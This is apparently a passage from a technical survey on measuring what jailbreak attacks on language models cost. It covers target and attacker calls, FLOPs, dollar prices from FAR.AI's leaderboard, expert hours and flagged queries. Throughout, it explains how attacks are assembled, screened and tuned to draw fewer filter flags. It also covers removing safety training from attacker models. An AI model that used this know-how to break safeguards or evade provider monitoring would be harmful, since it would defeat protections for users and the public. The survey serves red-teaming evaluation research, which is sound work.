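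Whether Generation Exploitation or GCG had the bigger budget depends on the unit. Generation Exploitation used 392 times as many responses, but at the rates in the earlier worked example, GCG's search takes about 260 times as much computation as generating 392 responses. Based on these numbers, an attacker with a private copy of the model might well prefer Generation Exploitation. But the numbers don't show that it beats a GCG run with more samples, and Beyer and colleagues found that extra samples help GCG a good deal.

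Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of the reported gain came from repetition. On two Llama 2 models, they drew 49 responses per request at each of the 49 settings. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at nearly every setting, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose sharply with temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

Two models can have the same success rate for a single response but very different rates after many tries. If a model always answers the same fifth of requests and never answers the rest, the success rate is 20% however many times each request is tried. If it has a one-in-five chance of answering any request on each try, the rate for a single response is still 20%, but it rises to almost 100% after 49 tries. Raising the temperature made the models behave somewhat less like the first case and more like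 the second.

Repeating a request can work even without an attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, at least one response passed the judge for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, using a different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model with about 50 attempts. Part of the 83% is due to the requests, many of which Chouldechova and colleagues found were not harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps). Still, an attack scored on its best of 50 attempts should beat 50 plain repetitions.

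### Discounting successes by the number of calls

Menon and Cheng want to keep a single score but make it fall as an attack uses more calls. They argue that every extra call gives the deployed system another opportunity to detect the attack. Each request receives the score

$$Z_i = \max\left\{0,\ S_i - c\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2\right\}$$

S_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K_i is the number of target calls after the first, and N is the maximum value of K_i. The constant c, which Menon and Cheng set to 0.2, determines the size of the penalty. A success on the first call scores 1, a success that uses the whole budget scores 0.8, and a failure scores 0. ASR_STEP is the average score over all requests.

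They tested GCG with 250 steps, PAIR with 20, and PAP, an attack in which a model rewrites the request once in persuasive terms. PAP makes one target call, so its two scores are the same. In each pair below, the ordinary success rate comes first and ASR_STEP second, both in percent:

| Target | GCG | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0 / 45.3 | 17.0 / 13.6 | 16.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0 / 39.0 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 25.0 |
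| Zephyr 7B | 53.0 / 45.1 | 60.0 / 48.0 | 60.8 |

PAIR's discounted scores are exactly 0.8 times its success rates on all three models, which is possible only if every success was counted as using the full budget. Menon and Cheng write that PAIR used all 20 iterations, although under their own definition an attack stops at its first success. In the original PAIR experiments, most successes came at the first or second attempt. If every success on Zephyr had come at the second call, PAIR's discounted score there would have been almost equal to its 60% success rate.

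This way of counting changes the ranking. PAIR has a higher success rate than PAP on Vicuna and Mistral but a lower ASR_STEP on both. On Mistral the ASR_STEP gap is so small that PAIR would have stayed ahead if its successes had come even one step before the end. Menon and Cheng suggest that PAIR's larger discount reflects a higher cost per iteration, but the formula doesn't include cost per iteration.

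GCG also runs through its whole budget, but Menon and Cheng count its steps only up to the one that produced the suffix with the lowest loss (the quantity GCG tries to minimise). The published scores imply that this step typically came 87% to 90% of the way through. An attacker can't know which suffix is best until the run is over, so they have to run the later steps too. Counting every step would lower the Vicuna score from 45.3% to 43.2%. The detection argument supports counting only messages that a provider could see, which would raise the score to 54% because GCG's steps run on the attacker's own machine.

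A more serious problem is that N differs between attacks. PAIR loses a fifth of its score for 20 steps because 20 was its limit, while GCG loses less than that for more than 200 steps. With a common N based on GCG's 250 steps, PAIR's score on Zephyr would be 59.9% even if every success took all 20 calls. As published, ASR_STEP measures the fraction of its own step limit that an attack used, which the experimenter can change by changing the limit.

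The shape of the penalty is also a guess. If each extra call had the same chance q of ending the attack, the attack would still be running after K extra calls with probability (1 − q)^K, which falls fastest at the start. The squared penalty instead grows fastest at the end of the budget, so a success halfway through loses 0.05 and one at the end loses 0.2. This might suit a provider that tolerates a few violations and then acts. Menon and Cheng haven't fitted the penalty to any provider's behaviour, and they leave the effectiveness of detection to later work.

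### Calls that draw a flag

Fair-ASR and ASR_STEP both charge the same for a call that a filter catches as for one that passes. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue against this for attacks on image classifiers, where the attacker alters a forbidden image until the classifier lets it through. They write the cost as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

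Every query costs c_0, and a query that the classifier flags costs an additional c_flagged, because it may lead to throttling or a ban. A guess based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter is that a flag costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query. Facebook, for instance, allowed 1,000 photos in one album but restricted an account after seven violations. In the existing attacks that were measured, between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged.

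They then redesigned one of these attacks to draw fewer flags and ran both versions against a commercial detector of sexual images. The original needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The redesigned version needed 311 queries, 38% more, but only 79 were flagged. At seven flags per account, it would use up 12 accounts instead of 25. The redesigned version costs less overall once the extra cost of a flag is about that of one ordinary query, so the exact ratio hardly matters here.

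It matters a great deal for some of their other designs, which needed at least 350 times as many unflagged queries to reduce flags modestly. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators publish the counts of both flagged and unflagged queries and let readers supply the prices. Their own account numbers are hypothetical. No accounts were banned, because the detector's customers routinely submit such images.

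The argument also applies to language models, but the numbers from image attacks don't carry over. An image attack can make many of its queries with pictures that the classifier labels harmless, whereas nearly every jailbreak prompt contains the harmful request in some form. Refusals also differ from flags, since a model can refuse a prompt without any consequence for the account, and a provider can flag a prompt that the model answered. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack whose 660,000 queries cost only $330 but drew many flags. The accounts used were exempt from bans, and ordinary accounts would probably have been closed.

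He and colleagues come closest to measuring the difference. They ran three versions of an attack of their own on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 100 requests and up to 20 calls each, and recorded how often the serving interface marked a call as filtered. Their protocol charges one call for each of these, like any other. Dividing by the number of successes gives:

| Version | Target calls | Filtered | Successes | Calls per success | Filtered calls per success |
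|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 1,580 | 40.4% | 46 | 34 | 14 |
| Variant A | 1,198 | 15.1% | 57 | 21 | 3 |
| Variant B | 1,527 | 29.3% | 38 | 40 | 12 |

Variant A needs the fewest calls and the fewest filtered calls. The complete attack needs 1.6 times as many calls as variant A and more than 4 times as many filtered calls. It also needs fewer calls than variant B but more filtered ones, so variant B has the lower total once each filtered call counts as about three extra calls. This threshold is rough, because He and colleagues' main results imply 1,426 calls for the complete attack instead of 1,580, which would raise the threshold to about 12 at the same filter rate. Both thresholds are far below the ratio of 1,000 that Debenedetti and colleagues guessed for social media. But a filtered response doesn't necessarily count against the account, and He and colleagues didn't measure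 how many it takes before a provider suspends one.

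## The case for counting money, time and expert hours

Money could in principle put every kind of effort on one scale. API tokens, rented GPUs and an expert's working day all have prices, and an attacker who loses an account can usually pay to open another. Counting FLOPs leaves out human work, and counting target calls leaves out whatever the attacker does before sending a message. Most attackers would also weigh an attack's cost against its gain in money.

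In July 2026, the AI research nonprofit FAR.AI tried to work out how much it costs to break the safeguards on four companies' flagship models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) puts the price at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no jailbreak of the kind they were looking for in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The search behind the prices

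These are prices for a universal jailbreak, which Timm and colleagues define as an attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain. They wrote 72 requests for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They also assembled 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidates. Every candidate is a fixed text. The team left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, such as GCG, because running them at this scale would have cost too much.

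Even fixed texts are expensive to test on every request, so each candidate went through a funnel:

1. It faced eight requests per domain and went on in a domain if it succeeded on at least four.
2. It then faced 24 new requests from that domain and again had to succeed on half.
3. Finally it faced all 72 and had to succeed on at least 54.

Of the 1,000 candidates, 63 were universal in at least one domain against Grok and 18 against Gemini. The headline price is the money spent on the search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Multiplying that price by the number found gives a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, or $3.65 and $5.00 per candidate. An attacker who tries one candidate at a time would need about 16 on average to break Grok and 56 to break Gemini.

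A successful jailbreak costs 4.8 times as much on Gemini as on Grok. Successes are 3.5 times rarer on Gemini, which reflects the safeguards, and testing a candidate costs 1.4 times as much, which depends on token prices and on how much the model writes. The estimate for Gemini is imprecise because it rests on only 18 successes. The 95% confidence interval on its success rate runs from 1.1% to 2.8%, which at the same total spending gives a cost per success of about $180 to $440. Grok's interval is $46 to $74, well below that range, so the uncertainty doesn't change which model costs more to jailbreak.

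### The price for an attacker who needs only one

An attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate what it would cost to find a single one, separately for each model and domain. Their "sequential smart" attacker takes candidates in random order, screens each on eight requests, and confirms any survivor on 103 more or less fresh ones, counting the eight already used. The number 103 comes from a standard formula for sample sizes. It is how many tests it takes to tell a candidate that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a miss. The expected price is

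$$\text{Price} = \bar{c}\,\bigl[8 + \bar{s}\,(103-8)\bigr]\cdot\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot R$$

Here c̄ is the average API cost of one attempt, and s̄ is the average chance that a candidate passes the screen. The bracket is therefore the average number of attempts per candidate. |V| is the number of candidates, and w_v is the chance that candidate v passes both the screen and the confirmation, so the fraction is the average number of candidates the attacker goes through. R corrects for near-duplicates and is at least 1.

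Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 5% of candidates pass the screen, and the weights of 1,000 candidates add up to 10. The attacker then makes 12.75 attempts per candidate and goes through 100 candidates, which costs about $64 if there are no near-duplicates. A "certified blind" attacker, who skips the screen and gives every candidate the full 103 tests, would pay $515.

The screen saves so much because it rarely errs in the costly direction. A candidate that works on 90% of requests almost always succeeds on four of eight, while one that works on 20% does so about 6% of the time. In the published estimates, screening cuts the price by a factor of between 5 and 11:

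| Target and attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, screening | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, blind | $719 | over $14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screening | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind | $3,300 | over $14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

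For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, every entry is "over $14,200".

The correction R, which measures how many building blocks the successful candidates share, is the least convincing part of the formula. If every pair of ten equally good candidates overlaps by half, R is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, and the formula multiplies the price by 5.5. Timm and colleagues reason that ten variants of one idea should count as one successful candidate. But their attacker tries candidates in random order, so if ten in 1,000 work, the attacker finds one equally soon whether or not the ten are similar. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to fix ten similar jailbreaks with one patch.

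The choice between the simple average and the modelled price can reverse a ranking. In its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, with an average of $24 per jailbreak. By the modelled price in the table above, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which the team broke Grok. The reason is probably near-duplicates, or jailbreaks that only just clear the 75% bar, which count for less in the pricing model. The launch statement also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain. But in the full report, a jailbreak counts if it is universal in any one domain, and neither random search nor an expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

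### Where the search found nothing

A search that finds no successful attack can still give a lower bound on cost. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.3%, a result known as the rule of three. An attacker would then need to try at least 333 candidates on average to find one that works. Timm and colleagues apply this rule by setting the sum of the weights in their formula to 3, and they report a lower bound of $14,200.

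All twelve combinations of model and domain without a jailbreak have the same bound, $14,200, for both the screening attacker and the blind attacker, which is odd. The formula should give different bounds for models with different token prices, and a much lower bound for the screening attacker, who makes only eight attempts with a candidate that fails the screen, while the blind attacker makes 103. If $14,200 is right for the blind attacker and hardly any candidates pass the screen, the screening attacker's bound should be about $1,100. Claude and GPT would still rank above Grok and Gemini, but the guaranteed gap to Grok's $58 would be about twentyfold instead of more than a hundredfold.

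The bound also applies only to average spending, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. At a success rate of 0.3%, about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100 candidates. The bound covers only attacks assembled from the same building blocks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model.

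The automated judge may have missed some successful jailbreaks in biology. Timm and colleagues had three automated evaluators score each response and required all three to agree. When people checked 600 responses, they found that this judge had wrongly accepted only 2.3% of the failures but had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score 67% and fall short of the 75% bar. They can't be spread quite evenly, because an expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the missing prices for biology are weaker evidence of good safeguards than they would be with a more accurate judge. The problem is less likely to affect the results for Claude and GPT, because the reviewers found no missed jailbreaks in 200 random responses from earlier versions of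 those models.

### What the dollars leave out

Timm and colleagues warn that their prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. For anyone else, they consider the figures only a guide to relative difficulty. According to the launch statement, some of the building blocks take about fifteen minutes to find with a search engine. But the team rewrote most of what it found, because providers tend to patch prompts that circulate widely. The prices don't include this rewriting or the work of writing the software.

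The formula's cost per attempt covers only the target's tokens, so it also leaves out the cost of the judge and of lost accounts. At 40 screening requests per candidate, an attacker would send roughly 640 prompts about weapons and cyberattacks to Grok before finding a jailbreak, and roughly 2,200 to Gemini. If a provider bans accounts after a few such prompts, replacing them could add a good deal to a bill of $58, depending on the price of a new account.

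The prices also depend on assumptions about testing. The typical price for Gemini is $3,300 with no screen and $285 with a screen of three requests. The ranking of the models stayed the same at every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, which supports using the prices for comparison. The prices are harder to take literally, because they fall when the attacker demands a more reliable jailbreak. A stricter standard takes fewer tests to confirm, and in this model that saves more than the added cost of finding the rarer jailbreaks that meet it. Much of the price comes from confirming that a jailbreak works, which a careless attacker could skip.

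Attackers don't control token prices, which have nothing to do with safety. If Grok's token price halved, its price on the leaderboard would fall from $58 to about $29 with no change in its safeguards. In its launch statement, FAR.AI treats a higher price as a sign of a better-defended model, but this holds only if tokens cost the same. The cost per query also varies widely between experiments. The Boundary Point Jailbreaking attack cost a twentieth of a cent per query, while the Grok search cost up to 9 cents per attempt. Evaluators can keep their results comparable as prices change by publishing the number of attempts and tokens along with the dollars. Readers in five years could still compare the 16 candidates for Grok with the 56 for Gemini, even though the $58 and $278 figures may be out of date.

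### Time on the clock

The best-known comparison of running times, which Chao and colleagues made with PAIR and GCG on Vicuna, is by now a piece of history. It also covered memory:

| Attack | Running time | Memory | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34 seconds | 366 MB (ordinary memory) | $0.026 |
| GCG | 1.8 hours | 72 GB (GPU memory) | not given |

These are averages for one harmful request, so PAIR's $0.026 isn't comparable with FAR.AI's prices for an attack that works across a domain. GCG's missing price is easy to estimate from GPU rent. At $2 an hour, for example, GCG would cost $3.60 per request, about 140 times as much as PAIR. It also takes about 190 times as long to run, so in this case the time and money ratios are similar.

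An attacker can shorten an attack without changing what it costs. The candidates in a GCG step don't depend on one another, so eight GPUs could share the tests and finish in about 14 minutes if splitting the work added no overhead, and the rent would still be $3.60. PAIR gains even more from running in parallel. If a round takes ten seconds, all 90 rounds take 15 minutes in sequence, but 30 seconds if the 30 conversations run at once. A running time of 34 seconds for PAIR therefore depends on how many simultaneous requests the API accepts.

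With FAR.AI's search, a faster attack costs more. Against Grok, testing one candidate at a time until one works costs $58 on average. Testing 50 at once costs about $183 and gives a 96% chance that at least one works. Testing all 1,000 at once would take no longer but would cost the full $3,700. If the provider limits the rate of requests, the attacker would also need several accounts to run tests in parallel. Elapsed time is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states how many machines and accounts were running, and the total cost is usually a more stable measure.

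### Expert hours

Adding people speeds up human work less reliably than adding GPUs speeds up GCG. Expert hours can also distinguish between models that have the same success rate. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reports that the institute's testers have broken the safeguards of every frontier model they tried, so the success rate is 100% for all of them. But the testers needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

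Davies is referring to universal jailbreaks, meaning reusable recipes for getting accurate help with a harmful process that takes many exchanges. The hours seem more closely related to the developers' work on safeguards than to the models' general ability. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

An increase from ten minutes to seven hours is a factor of 42, but the testers were changing too. Davies points out that attackers become more sophisticated as defences improve. A tester with the skills of six months earlier might have needed much longer than seven hours, so the factor may understate how much the safeguards improved. A newcomer would presumably need longer still. Expert hours are also harder to reproduce than GPU time, because other people can rent the same machine but few can hire this team.

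Developers have also published the total hours spent testing a defence. Timm and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic paper on its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters around a model. The paper's title refers to "thousands of hours of red teaming", which means attacking a system to test it. Such a total shows how thoroughly people tested the defence, but it must be divided by the number of jailbreaks they found to show how much effort each one took. Three successes in 3,000 hours would give 1,000 hours per jailbreak. With no successes, the rule of three would give a lower bound of 1,000 hours, but this assumes that the testers' chance of success stayed the same from hour to hour, which is doubtful because people learn as they go.

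FAR.AI's experiment offers a more direct look at what expertise is worth. Besides the random pool, an experienced red-teamer specified 500 candidates by hand from the same building blocks, and the team tested them in the same way:

| Target | Universal, random pool | Universal, expert pool | Ratio of yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) | 26 |
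| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | – |

Timm and colleagues describe the gain as roughly tenfold, which is about right for the number of jailbreaks found. But the expert pool was half the size of the random one, so the gain per candidate is larger. Expertise also narrows the gap between the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini. A random candidate was 3.5 times as likely to work on Grok as on Gemini, but an expert's candidate was only 1.7 times as likely. An expert would therefore find Gemini's safeguards less of an obstacle than the prices of $58 and $278 suggest.

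The expert's yield could probably have been higher, because the expert had to spread the 500 candidates evenly over 23 basic strategies and didn't tailor them to any one model. But the expert mostly found more of the same weaknesses as random search. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains, the success rates of the expert and random pools had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search seems good enough to find where a model is weak, even if it understates how weak it is.

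FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out the expert's hours. They are prices for random search, and the formula has no term for wages. Those wages can matter more than anything in the formula. Suppose the red-teamer charges $100 an hour. On Grok, expertise can save at most the $58 that random search would have cost, so hiring the expert saves money only if they need less than 35 minutes to specify a candidate that works. On Gemini, the limit is about 2.8 hours. Against a weak model, then, it may be cheapest to let a program try candidates at random. Expertise is worth paying for when random search is expensive, as it is with well-defended models, but FAR.AI's expert also found nothing on those models.

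All 500 candidates came from one person, so the experiment can't show how much experts differ. If another red-teamer had half the yield on Gemini, the ratio of 26 would drop to 13. A fair estimate of expert effort would need several people at each skill level, working on the same target and recording their hours.

### Scores that combine several kinds of effort

Security evaluators have long faced the problem that time, skill and equipment don't reduce to one unit. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying products such as smart cards, deals with it through a score called attack potential. Evaluators give an attack points for five things:

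- the time it takes
- the expertise it requires
- how much the attacker must know about the product
- how much access to the product the attacker needs
- the equipment

They add up the points, and the total places the attack in a band from basic to beyond high. A product earns a given rating if it withstands the attacks in that band.

On such a scale, GCG would get points for equipment, Best-of-N for access to the target, and a handwritten template for time and expertise. The scale includes human work without assigning it a wage. But convention sets the number of points for each factor, and the usual table suits attacks on hardware better than jailbreaks. It gives no points for time if an attack takes a day or less, so ten minutes and seven hours would score the same. An evaluator would need a finer scale to show the progress that Davies describes.

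Anthropic has drafted a composite score for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Two of its four components concern the attacker's effort. "Ease of weaponization" covers the labour and skill needed to turn a known technique into a working attack, and "discoverability" covers how hard the technique is to obtain. A public technique gets the full score for discoverability, while one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. The other two components measure how much more attackers can do with the jailbreak than with their existing tools, and how many different tasks it works on. The sum determines a level from 0 to 4, which Anthropic may raise for special reasons but not lower. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating system in November 2026.

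These scores rate how urgent a jailbreak is, and for that purpose it makes sense to add effort and harm together. They are less useful for measuring cost, because an easily found jailbreak of modest power can get the same total as a powerful one that takes months to find.

Every estimate of human effort also depends on what other people have already published. Once someone posts a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the next attacker needs only the time to copy it. The effort rises again if the provider patches the jailbreak, as FAR.AI's team expected providers to have done with the best-known prompts. Anthropic illustrates a similar effect with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have scored high for capability gain, but it would score zero today because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.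 An estimate in expert hours should therefore include a date, just as a price in dollars should, and a list of the public material that the experts were allowed to use.

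## The case for keeping several budgets apart

FLOPs, dollars and attack-potential points each reduce an attack's cost to one total. An evaluator can also report the parts of that cost separately. The paper by He and colleagues lists attacker calls and target calls in separate columns. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that tests 13 attacks, reports tokens and running time separately, along with success, stability and transfer to other models.

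The main reason to keep the budgets apart is that attackers can't freely exchange one resource for another. An attacker with a suspended account can't use idle GPUs to send more messages from it, and a large API budget doesn't give a beginner an expert's skill. Combining the budgets into one total also requires weighting them, and readers may not notice or agree with the weights. If the evaluator publishes the separate figures, readers can apply their own weights, but they can't recover those figures from a total.

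### The weights inside a total

Menon and Cheng give no reason for setting the constant c in their discounted success rate at 0.2. Every PAIR success carries the full penalty, so PAIR scores 31(1 − c) on Mistral, while the single-call attack PAP scores 25. The two tie at c = 0.19, so PAP leads at the published value but PAIR would lead at 0.15. On Vicuna they tie at about 0.05. Menon and Cheng also publish the ordinary success rate, and the gap between it and the discounted rate is proportional to c, so a reader who prefers c = 0.1 can halve the gap to get the new score.

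A total in FLOPs also gives different weights to attacker calls and target calls. In the earlier worked example, PAIR's attacker call took 14 TFLOP and the target's response took 4, so the total counts one attacker call as 3.5 target calls. If the target had 100 billion parameters, its response would take 50 TFLOP, and an attacker call would count as only 0.28 target calls. The weight depends on the sizes of the models and the lengths of their texts, not on which resource the attacker is short of.

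### Comparing attacks without weights

Some comparisons need no weights at all. Attack X Pareto-dominates attack Y if X uses no more of any resource than Y and less of at least one. With T for target calls and A for attacker calls, this means

$$T_X \le T_Y \quad\text{and}\quad A_X \le A_Y$$

with at least one of the two strictly smaller. The attacks that no other attack dominates form the Pareto frontier.

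The comparison is only fair at equal success. He and colleagues therefore pick a success rate, such as 60%, and find the smallest target-call budget at which each attack reaches it. They then record the average number of attacker calls per request at that budget. The figures below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 target, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the attacker. Each cell gives the target-call budget first and the attacker calls second:

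| Attack | 30% success | 60% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 / 17.5 | 1 / 17.5 | 4 / 30.3 |
| TAP | 2 / 7.4 | 8 / 16.6 | 89 / 58.5 |
| PAIR | 3 / 2.3 | 13 / 7.1 | not reached |
| Rainbow Teaming | 3 / 3.5 | 11 / 7.5 | 82 / 20.0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 3 / 6.5 | 14 / 17.2 | not reached |
| GPTFuzzer | 5 / 5.5 | 53 / 29.6 | not reached |

ReNeLLM has the attacker model rewrite the request and then nests the result in an innocent-looking task. A filter checks whether each rewrite is still harmful, and if it isn't, the attacker model rewrites the request again. This all happens before the target is called, so there can be 17 attacker calls for a single target call. Rainbow Teaming builds an archive of varied prompts and reuses the strategies that worked. Like PAIR, it needs more target calls than ReNeLLM but fewer attacker calls.

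At 60% success, PAIR dominates AutoDAN-Turbo and GPTFuzzer, and the other four attacks form the frontier. At 90%, ReNeLLM and Rainbow Teaming both dominate TAP. No attack in the table uses the fewest calls of both kinds at any of the three success rates.

### The price at which the order reverses

To choose between two attacks on the frontier, an evaluator needs a price. Let p be the price of one attacker call, measured in target calls, so that an attack costs T + pA in total. Two attacks cost the same when

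$$p^{*} = \frac{T_Y - T_X}{A_X - A_Y}$$

For ReNeLLM (X) and PAIR (Y) at 60% success, this reversal price is (13 − 1)/(17.46 − 7.14), or 1.16. ReNeLLM is cheaper if an attacker call costs less than 1.16 times as much as a target call, and PAIR is cheaper if it costs more. At 30% success, the reversal price falls to 0.13, because PAIR then needs two more target calls than ReNeLLM but 15 fewer attacker calls.

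The evaluator doesn't need to know p exactly. Among the attacks that reach 60%, ReNeLLM is the cheapest when p is below 1.0, Rainbow Teaming when p is from 1.0 to 5.9, and PAIR when p is higher. TAP is on the frontier but is never the cheapest, because Rainbow Teaming is cheaper whenever p is high enough for TAP to beat ReNeLLM.

Reversal prices also show how much being on the frontier matters. He and colleagues also ran the attacks on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, with a different set of requests and Mistral 7B as the attacker model. At 60% success, ReNeLLM needed one target call and 3.83 attacker calls, while PAIR needed seven and 3.79. Both are on the frontier, but PAIR saves only 0.04 attacker calls and uses six more target calls. An attacker call would have to cost more than 150 times as much as a target call for PAIR to be the better choice.

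These prices combine a cap, T, with an average, A. In the first example, PAIR can make up to 13 target calls but stops when it succeeds. It makes about one attacker call per target call, so it probably averages a little over seven target calls. Using averages for both T and A lowers the reversal price from 1.16 to about 0.6. The average matters more to an attacker who pays for each message, while the cap matters more to one whose account will be blocked after a limited number of messages.

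Two columns can also leave out a large expense. He and colleagues don't count calls to ReNeLLM's filter or to the judge. In *AutoRISE* (2026), which describes an automated search for attack strategies, judging accounted for 54% to 72% of the API spending.

### Attacker calls against closed models

The attack of their own that He and colleagues tested in three versions on Claude is called ReCode. It rewrites the request once, changes some characters at random as Best-of-N does, and places the result in a code template. Each attempt takes one attacker call and one target call. They also compared it with older attacks, on the same 100 requests and with the same cap of 20 target calls. The table gives the success rate, then the average number of attacker calls per request:

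| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 50% / 45.0 | 12% / 46.4 | 43% / 48.8 |
| ReNeLLM | 31% / 26.0 | 54% / 18.7 | 21% / 26.3 |
| ReCode | 85% / 7.2 | 80% / 7.5 | 46% / 14.3 |

TAP and ReNeLLM are hard to rank on GPT-5 and Claude because TAP succeeds more often but makes more attacker calls. Dividing attacker calls by the success rate brings the two close together. On Claude, TAP needs about 114 attacker calls per success and ReNeLLM about 125, compared with 31 for ReCode. At the same cap on target calls, ReCode succeeds more often than either and makes fewer attacker calls on all three models, so its lead in this table doesn't depend on the price of an attacker call.

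ReCode's advantage depends on which columns are in the table. The same team designed the attack and chose the measures, and it built ReCode from parts that had needed few target and attacker calls in its own comparison. People wrote the code templates and rewriting instructions in advance, and neither column includes that work. One of the team's checks is reassuring, though. When the team put ReNeLLM's filter back into ReCode, average attacker calls over five targets rose from 7.0 to 19.0, and the success rate fell slightly, from 81.0% to 77.6%. Much of ReCode's reduction in calls therefore seems to come from removing a step that other attacks could also do without.

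The figures for ReNeLLM are harder to reconcile. On the same 100 requests and with the same attacker model, it made an average of 17.46 attacker calls before its first message to the Llama target. Neither the target nor the final judge can affect that number, so a whole attack on any other target should average at least as many attacker calls. Against the open model gpt-oss-20b, a whole attack averaged 10.21. Some setting probably differed between the two experiments, but He et al. don't say which. If the lower figure is right, the reversal price between ReNeLLM and PAIR at 60% success is at least 3.9 instead of 1.16.

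### An attacker call is not a fixed unit

Keeping attacker calls in their own column avoids weighing them against target calls, but it still counts every attacker call equally, even though some are much longer than others. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Xu and colleagues measured about 74,000 tokens for PAIR and 5,700 for ReNeLLM, counting both the attacker model and the target. PAIR used about 13 times as many tokens, although He and colleagues' counts give it fewer attacker calls. PAIR's long attacker calls explain part of the gap. PAIR also succeeded less often in these tests (37% against 66%), so more of its searches probably ran to the limit.

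Attacker models also differ in skill, even at the same size. To limit this problem, He and colleagues gave all the attacks a 7-billion-parameter attacker model, then repeated the runs with Mistral 7B in place of Qwen2.5 7B. PAIR's average success rate at 100 target calls rose from 54% to 63%, while Rainbow Teaming's fell from 77% to 66%. Rainbow Teaming dropped from second to fourth among the seven attacks that use an attacker model.

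In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of skill on a larger scale. They ran PAIR, TAP and two other attacks on more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with up to 25 attempts per request. Models with safety training often refuse to help with an attack, so they first removed that training from the attacker models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples. An attacker model's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

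For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models' scores. If a is the attacker model's score and t the target's, both as fractions, the median trend is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = 1.73\,\bigl[\operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t)\bigr] - 0.79$$

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). Against a target that scores 0.6, an attacker model that scores 0.4 would succeed on about 10% of requests, and one that scores 0.6 on about 31%. The cap on attempts is the same in both cases. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predict, so the formula is a rough guide at best.

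Differences in attacker models can distort comparisons between published attacks. Crescendo, which spreads a request over several turns, did worse overall than PAIR and TAP when Panfilov and colleagues gave all three the same query budget. They attribute Crescendo's original success to its attacker model, GPT-4. If they are right, part of Crescendo's apparent advantage came from using a more capable and more expensive attacker model.

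However, a model's price and size do not predict this skill well. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models the same instructions and ten turns of conversation with each of nine targets. DeepSeek-R1 obtained the most harmful grade of response for 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B, which has 235 billion parameters, did so for 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its aim to the target or confused its own role with the target's.

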